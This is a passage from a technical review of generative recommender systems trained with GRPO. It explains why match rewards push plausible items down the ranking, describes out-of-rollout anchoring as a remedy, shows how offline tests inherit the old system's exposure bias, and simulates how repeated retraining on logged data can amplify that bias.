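which is negative whenever $s$ is below one in 16. An item that is the right answer 5% of the time therefore loses probability on balance. In a catalogue of 3,459 office products, it is still about 170 times as likely to be the right answer as an item picked at random.

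Shared parameters spread the damage to other users. If every history had its own probabilities, an update would change only the logits of the candidates in that history's group. A target outside the group could not lose its place, because a group without the target produces no update under this reward. In a real network, lowering the ink's probability for one printer owner also lowers it for similar customers, including those who would have bought it. Less plausible items that the policy rarely proposes receive few penalties and move ahead.

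The logging policy can make this worse. Suppose users would choose each of two items 10% of the time when shown it. The old system showed the first to 90% of the relevant users and the second to 20%, so the log records them as targets 9% and 2% of the time. If the groups have the same shares, the average advantage is +0.11 for the first item and −0.18 for the second. The match reward therefore raises the first and lowers the second, although users would choose them equally often when shown them.

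Counting unshown items as rejections does more damage here than in the earlier case. Users would rarely have liked an item drawn at random from the catalogue, so labelling it a rejection is seldom wrong. A trained policy proposes the items it scores as most relevant, so the same label is wrong much more often. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to having only one recorded choice per history, which would be a problem even if users had seen everything. Their Amazon review data contain no exposure records, so they can't be used to measure how much past exposure adds to the loss.

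### Tests of the explanation

Training with only positive advantages raised hit@500 on office products by 1.2 points instead of lowering it, but eliminated the gain at the top of the list. Training with only negative advantages lowered hit@500 by 19 to 21 points on office and industrial products. The negative advantages therefore cause the loss in hit@500, but they also improve the first ten results, because the target moves up when its competitors move down.

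The weighted training described above also has no negative updates, and it is consistent with this result. In Chidambaram and colleagues' experiments, exponential weights raised HR@50 by 2.8% to 9.2% on the public datasets and also improved accuracy in the top ten. Differences between ratings may explain why this method improves the top of the list when a positive match reward alone doesn't. The experiments didn't measure longer lists, so whether the method avoids a loss at 500 is unknown.

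A second test used DPO, which compares the target with one negative example at a time. Hit@500 on office products fell by 4.1 points, with no gain at the top of the ranking, when the negatives came from the SFT policy's own best candidates, but it hardly changed when they were drawn at random from the whole catalogue. So the choice of negatives matters even without GRPO's groups and standardised rewards.

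In a third test, Chen and colleagues predicted, before reinforcement learning began, which users it would harm. They took the SFT policy's 16 best candidates for every training history, calculated the advantages those candidates would receive, and summed them for each item. On office products, 45% of test users had a target with a negative total. After training, hit@500 fell by 27.4 points for users whose targets had the most negative totals and rose by about 3 points for those whose targets had positive totals. The prediction is strong evidence for the explanation because it identifies the affected users without using the trained policy. The result comes from a single training run that used a slightly different drift penalty from the main experiments.

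Hit@500 also rose, by 9.6 points, for the few targets that had never appeared among the training candidates. Match rewards therefore harm only those rare items that are plausible enough for the policy to propose but are recorded as the target too rarely to offset the penalties.

### Anchoring the items outside the group

Out-of-rollout anchoring, the remedy that Chen and colleagues propose, leaves GRPO unchanged for the 16 candidates and adds a loss for items outside the group. For each history, the algorithm draws a set $\mathcal{A}$ of 16 such items. It rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, both under the frozen SFT policy $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ and under the policy in training:

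$$q_0(i) = \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(i \mid x)}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}} \pi_{\text{SFT}}(j \mid x)}, \qquad q_\theta(i) = \frac{\pi_\theta(i \mid x)}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}} \pi_\theta(j \mid x)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{GRPO}} + \alpha \sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} q_0(i)\,\log\frac{q_0(i)}{q_\theta(i)}.$$

Suppose three anchor items have probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 under SFT. If training halves all three, their rescaled probabilities stay at 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and the added term is zero. If training halves only the first, the rescaled probabilities become equal and the term rises to about 0.006. GRPO can therefore move probability from the rest of the catalogue to its best candidates, but the term penalizes changes in the anchor items' relative probabilities.

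The algorithm chooses anchor items that resemble the candidates: half share their first two codes with a candidate, and the other half share the first code. On office products, items that share a first code with one of the SFT policy's 16 best candidates make up 12% of the catalogue but include 44% of the targets ranked between 17th and 500th. The anchor is therefore concentrated in the region where GRPO does most of its damage.

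| hit@500 | SFT | GRPO | GRPO with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office products | 52.84% | 47.69% | 52.14% |
| Industrial products | 53.23% | 51.72% | 53.63% |
| Beauty products | 37.16% | 36.67% | 37.39% |
| Toys | 35.18% | 35.14% | 35.60% |
| Sports goods | 29.88% | 29.21% | 30.11% |

On office products, the anchor recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 points that GRPO lost. It also kept GRPO's improvement at the top of the ranking, with an nDCG@10 of 12.64% compared with 12.55% for plain GRPO. The difference in nDCG@10 between the two was not significant on any dataset. The anchor helped even more with REINFORCE++, another policy-gradient algorithm, which lowered hit@500 on office products to 37.9% without the anchor but only to 51.2% with it.

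A KL penalty on the rollout group can't do this, because it doesn't directly constrain items outside the group. Adding a supervised loss, as JD.com and Kuaishou do, might help, since it raises the target's probability even when the target isn't among the candidates. Chen and colleagues don't compare the anchor with that loss, so it is unclear how much the anchor would add to a system that already uses the loss.

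The anchor also preserves the mistakes in the SFT policy's ordering. If that policy ranks an item low because the old system rarely showed it, the anchor discourages any change in its position relative to similar items. Chen and colleagues also suggest improving the reward by counting the choices of users with similar histories as acceptable. The reward would then not penalize recommending the ink if other printer owners had bought it, but it would still penalize an equally suitable product that the shop had never shown to any of them.

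## Evaluation when the test data share the bias

Most of the accuracy figures above, including those for out-of-rollout anchoring, measure how often a policy recovers an item that someone chose from an earlier system's recommendations. A ranker trained on the same kind of log can match the test data even where both are wrong.

### What a hit measures

In the earlier model of missing feedback, the log records a click on item $i$ with probability $\theta_i\gamma_i$, where $\theta_i$ is the chance of exposure and $\gamma_i$ is the chance of relevance. A list's expected hit rate is therefore roughly proportional to the sum of $\theta_i\gamma_i$ over its items, but its value to someone who sees the whole list depends on the sum of $\gamma_i$.

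Suppose 10% of users would choose item A if they saw it and 30% would choose item B, and the old system showed A to 90% of users and B to 2%. The log then records 9% of users choosing A and 0.6% choosing B. A policy that recommends A gets 15 times as many hits on this log as one that recommends B, although three times as many users would choose B if they saw it.

An item the old system never showed can't be a test target. If nine of a policy's top ten items are absent from the log, HR@10 is the same whether those nine are excellent or useless, so the test can't detect a reward that drives out good unexposed items. When GRPO lowered HR@10 at JD.com, the drop alone couldn't show whether the policy had got worse or had moved to good items missing from the log.

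### How well logged tests agree with fuller data

Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, checked standard offline held-out tests against much denser feedback. They ranked 97 model configurations on MovieLens and 123 on KuaiRec by each method, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

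On MovieLens, the best agreement was $\tau = 0.43$, so the standard test ordered about 72% of pairs of models correctly. When the aim was to fill the top ten with films that people were very interested in, the best agreement was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. On KuaiRec, every version of the standard test had a negative $\tau$, from −0.17 to −0.59, which is worse than ordering the models at random.

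On KuaiRec's dense data, the best model had an nDCG@10 of 0.67, but it scored zero on the logged test that agreed best with the dense test. A baseline that only adds average user and item effects came third of 123 on the dense data and also scored zero on that logged test.

This is a reason for caution about offline tests, but it doesn't measure exposure bias alone. The MovieLens judgements come from 51 people, who rated films that several recommenders had suggested. Parajuli and colleagues point out that KuaiRec's data aren't in time order, and that treating viewing times as ratings may have hurt some models. The dataset's construction may also have contributed, because *KuaiRec* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) removed all the dense feedback from the training data, leaving no examples of the user-video pairs used in the dense test. The models were older recommenders, not generative ones.

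### When discounted gain estimates online reward

Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) gives an item less credit the lower it appears in a list. Jeunen and colleagues worked out when it gives an unbiased estimate of the reward a new system would get from real users. If a logged item $a$ with reward $c$ appeared at position $k$, and the new system would put it at position $k'$, the item contributes

$$c \times \frac{P(\text{viewed} \mid k')}{P(\text{viewed} \mid k)}.$$

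If the new system moves an item from a position that 30% of users view to one that 90% view, each click logged at the old position counts three times. The estimate requires five assumptions.

| Assumption | In a generative recommender |
|---|---|
| Rewards in one session don't depend on recommendations in others | Fails if recommendations change later behaviour |
| The chance of viewing an item depends only on its position | Plausible in some feeds, doubtful on a page of small pictures |
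| An item's reward doesn't depend on the items around it | Fails when items compete or complement each other |
| The chance of a click is the chance of a view times the item's quality | Fails if position also affects how much users trust an item |
| The old system had some chance of showing every item the new one would show | Fails for many newly generated items |

The last failure matters most here. An item with no logged exposure contributes nothing to the sum, so the estimate assigns it zero value. Jeunen and colleagues simplify their formula by keeping the candidate generator fixed and changing only the order of its candidates. A generative policy replaces the candidate generator, so it does not meet that condition.

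Most papers also use a standard discount of $1/\log_2(k+1)$ instead of measured viewing rates, which biases the estimate even if all five assumptions hold. Many then divide each user's DCG by the best possible value to get nDCG, which can reverse a comparison. Suppose item A is worth 1 to each of two users, and item B is worth 0 to the first and 2.5 to the second. Recommending B to both gives the higher average reward, 1.25 against 1, but after normalisation A has the higher average, 0.70 against 0.50. This reversal can't happen in tests with a single target per history, because the best possible value is then 1 for everyone.

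Jeunen and colleagues compared their estimates with a week-long live test on more than 40 million users. For explicit signals such as likes in the main feed, the correlation with the new ranking system's real daily results was 0.91 for the DCG estimates and −0.80 for nDCG. The published p-values imply that each correlation is based on five or six days. In a second analysis, both metrics had the right sign for all 20 improvements that live tests had confirmed. Since every case was a real improvement, this doesn't show how often the metrics would score a harmful change as an improvement.

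### Data with random or nearly complete exposure

A few public datasets avoid most of the old system's influence by showing people items at random or by showing them almost everything.

| Dataset | Users | Items | Random or near-complete responses | Responses per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | 290 | 300 | 4,640 | 15 |
| Yahoo!R3 | 5,400 | 1,000 | 54,000 | 54 |
| Open Bandit | no user IDs | 80 | 2,691,861 | 33,648 |
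| KuaiRand | 27,285 | 7,583 | 1,186,059 | 156 |
| KuaiRec | 1,411 | 3,327 | 4,676,570 | 1,406 |

KuaiRec has the most complete data on each user, but it includes only users and videos that already had many recorded views. The missing videos were then inserted into those users' feeds over 15 days. KuaiRec acknowledges that this selection favours popular videos. KuaiRand's random pool avoids that problem but covers only about 0.02% of the 32 million videos in its ordinary log, so a policy that can recommend any of the 32 million will rarely propose one from the pool.

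*When Category Means Move* uses KuaiRand to compare ordinary and random showings for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. With repeat viewing capped at 100%, people watched on average 34% of a video's length when the recommender chose it and 13% when it was inserted at random. Some of this gap arises because the recommender shows people videos they are likely to enjoy. A ranker whose inputs capture how well videos suit people could predict both figures correctly.

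Across 38 content categories, the average gap was 0.19. Removing the shift common to all categories reduced it to 0.05. GRPO cancels errors that all candidates share, so the smaller figure better indicates what could affect a policy, although gaps between individual videos may be larger. Seven of the top ten categories were the same in both logs. Random data from nine days in April also helped correct the following week's ordinary log. Correcting each category separately left an average error of 0.025, compared with 0.053 for a single correction across all categories.

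### How to score a policy on random data

Even test data from randomly shown items can mislead if researchers use an ordinary metric. *Debias Can Be Unreliable* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) examines Recall@5, the share of a user's liked items that a model ranks in its top five. Researchers usually rank only the randomly shown items. If those are 80 of KuaiRec's 3,327 videos, the top five of the sample corresponds to roughly the top 208 of the catalogue, far more than a user would see.

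The correction ranks the whole catalogue, takes the score of the item just below the cut-off, and counts how many of the liked items that were shown at random score higher. The table compares both methods with the true result on KuaiRec.

| Training method | Usual Recall@5 on random data | Corrected estimate | True Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, not debiased | 48.59% | 2.67% | 2.57% |
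| Inverse propensity weights | 48.89% | 2.73% | 2.66% |
| Doubly robust | 48.49% | 2.67% | 2.62% |
| AutoDebias | 51.81% | 3.23% | 3.17% |
| DNS | 52.88% | 2.45% | 2.37% |

The usual evaluation method ranks DNS first, though it is really last. Propensity weights and doubly robust training barely improve on the plain model, and on Yahoo!R3 the corrected estimates put both well below the plain model.

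The correction removes bias but leaves little data at the top of the list. Replay, another unbiased method, also leaves little data. It keeps the random showings that a new policy would also have made and averages their rewards. If a policy recommends ten videos from KuaiRand's pool to each user, about 1,560 of the 1.19 million random showings will match. At a 20% click rate, the 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points. Off-policy estimates from ordinary logs can use more of the data, but they need known propensities and involve the large weights described earlier.

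*ACT* (2025) describes a less disruptive experiment on a live system. On a small share of requests, the system shows two randomly chosen candidates in prominent positions, and engineers check how users respond to the one that a scoring formula ranks higher. This is close to a suitable test for a reward model, because GRPO depends on how the ranker orders candidates for one user. But the pairs come from the existing candidate pool, so engineers would need to draw some from the new policy's output.

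### A reference ranker

A company with its own random traffic can train a second ranker on it and use that ranker only for evaluation. Engineers would score the policy's top recommendations with both rankers during training. If the average score from the reward ranker keeps rising while the average from the second ranker stays flat or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the reward ranker's errors.

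Unlike AliExpress's separate evaluator, such a ranker would avoid many of the errors that exposure causes. In the umbrella example, a ranker trained on random showings would learn the average over all days, even without weather data, and reveal the overestimate. The reference ranker also has errors, and if engineers use it to choose among many checkpoints, they will start to select for those errors.

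A simpler use of random traffic is to group items by past exposure and compare predicted with actual click rates in each group. To estimate a click rate $p$ to within $h$ at 95% confidence takes

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{h^2}$$

showings. For a 5% click rate and a margin of 0.5 points, $n$ is about 7,300. Ten exposure groups need 73,000 random showings, which a large platform can collect quickly. Splitting each group into 20 product categories raises the total to 1.46 million, more than KuaiRand contains. These averages also can't show whether the ranker orders one user's candidates correctly, so they complement the paired test.

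### What live tests leave out

*Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes A/B tests as the most realistic form of evaluation but mostly unavailable to academic researchers. A/B tests record responses to items that the old system never showed, which is impossible when the test targets come from logs.

Live tests still measure only what the two systems recommend. If neither system shows a good item, the loss appears in neither group's results. Most of the live tests described above, including AdaGRPO's, lasted between a week and about a month and measured clicks, viewing time or sales, so they could miss users who gradually lose interest or sellers who leave. An A/B test of a complete system also can't show whether exposure bias caused a difference in results.

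### A test that would isolate exposure

To isolate the effect of exposure bias, researchers could train the same ranker architecture on an ordinary log and on an equally large log of random showings. They could then optimise a copy of the same starting policy against each ranker, with the same algorithm and settings, and evaluate both policies on random showings that were not used to train either ranker.

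A third ranker would help explain any difference between the policies trained with the first two. Researchers could train it on the random log after removing showings until each item had as many as in the ordinary log. If its policy did as badly as the one from the ordinary log, the cause would be too little feedback on some items. If it did better, the cause would more likely be which users the old system chose to show each item.

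Krause and colleagues ran something close to the first half of this test, but did not train a policy on the scores. Their paired datasets differed only in exposure. They also set aside a group of users for evaluation and did not train on those users' choices among the 50 courses whose exposure varied. Any change in these users' recommendations therefore came from what other people had seen.

KuaiRand is large enough for a modest version of the full test. Alongside the 893,793 random showings counted earlier, it contains 219,707 ordinary ones from the same dates, videos and part of the app. Training on 219,707 showings of each kind would leave about 674,000 random showings for replay. Only about 1,190 of those would match a policy's top ten, so the test could miss a difference of 3 percentage points in a 20% click rate. Judging the top 50 would reduce the difference it could miss to about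 1.4 points, but would be less informative about the items people see first. The thinned log would have to be even smaller, because popular videos have far more ordinary showings than random ones.

### The retraining loop

The discussion so far assumes a fixed ranker, but companies retrain their rankers. A policy shows the items that the current ranker favours, and the next ranker is trained on the resulting log. That ranker has more evidence about these items and less about the rest, and its scores train the next policy. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* warns that this cycle can intensify biases over time.

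Whether the bias grows depends on how the ranker treats small samples and how long it keeps old data. Take two items, A with a true click rate of 10% and B with 12%. The old system gave A 9,000 showings and B 1,000. The ranker pulls uncertain estimates towards the catalogue's average click rate of 5%, as if each item had 1,000 extra showings at that rate:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{clicks} + 50}{\text{showings} + 1000}.$$

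A's score is 9.5% and B's is 8.5%, although B is better. With $\beta = 0.02$ in the earlier odds formula, training multiplies A's odds over B by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, so B's share of showings falls from 10% to 6.3%. The policy then makes another 10,000 showings in these proportions, engineers retrain the ranker, and the next round starts from the current policy. The table ignores random variation in clicks.

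| After round | B's share, ranker trained on newest log only | B's share, ranker trained on all logs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.07% | 5.7% |
| 7 | under 0.01% | 14.1% |

With only the newest log, B has less evidence each time, so its score sinks towards 5% and the better item disappears. With all the logs, evidence about B accumulates until its score passes A's in the fourth round, and the loop starts to correct itself. However, companies have a reason to drop old data, since tastes and stock change. Recovery also requires the policy to keep showing B sometimes. If it showed only its top-scored item, B would get no more feedback and its score would never improve.

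Overestimates are easier to correct, because users see those items and ignore them. Users see underestimated items less often, which leaves less data to correct those estimates. Repeated retraining therefore tends to remove overestimates and leave underestimates, the opposite of what a policy does with a frozen ranker.

In several simulations, feedback loops amplified bias. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, found that the loop made popular items more dominant and users' experiences more alike, with generally stronger effects on users in a minority group. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) reports that users become more alike with each cycle, and that those who become most alike tend to benefit least from the recommendations.

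Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, retrained recommenders repeatedly on simulated purchases based on Amazon data. Individual shoppers bought a wider range of products, but shoppers as a whole bought a narrower one. For example, if 100 shoppers each buy two products that nobody else buys, they buy 200 products between them. If they all switch to the same five bestsellers, each person's range grows from two to five while the total falls from 200 to five. All three studies model the users' responses, so the results show what the feedback loop can do under their modelling assumptions, not how strong it is on a real platform.

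### What exploration changes

Random showings can break the loop if engineers keep them in the training data long enough. Suppose the platform in the example splits 10% of each round's showings equally between A and B. B then gets at least 500 showings a round, but a ranker trained on the newest log alone would score it at about 7.3%, well below A's score. If engineers keep the random showings for four rounds and discard the rest of the old log, B has at least 2,000 showings and its score passes A's. If the two items were equally good, accurate scores would stop B's decline but wouldn't restore its lost share, because equal rewards leave the policy's odds unchanged.

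Simulated exploration is safer for users but less effective. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure*, replace some items in logged sequences with others and use a user model to predict the responses. This gives the recommender more varied training data, but the responses to unfamiliar items are predictions, so they can't correct an error that the user model and the ranker share.

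An A/B test can miss the benefit of exploration if clicks from both groups go into one log, because random showings to one group then improve the ranker for both. To measure the feedback loop on a live platform, a company would have to give each group its own log, ranker and policy through several rounds of retraining, with random showings to only one group.
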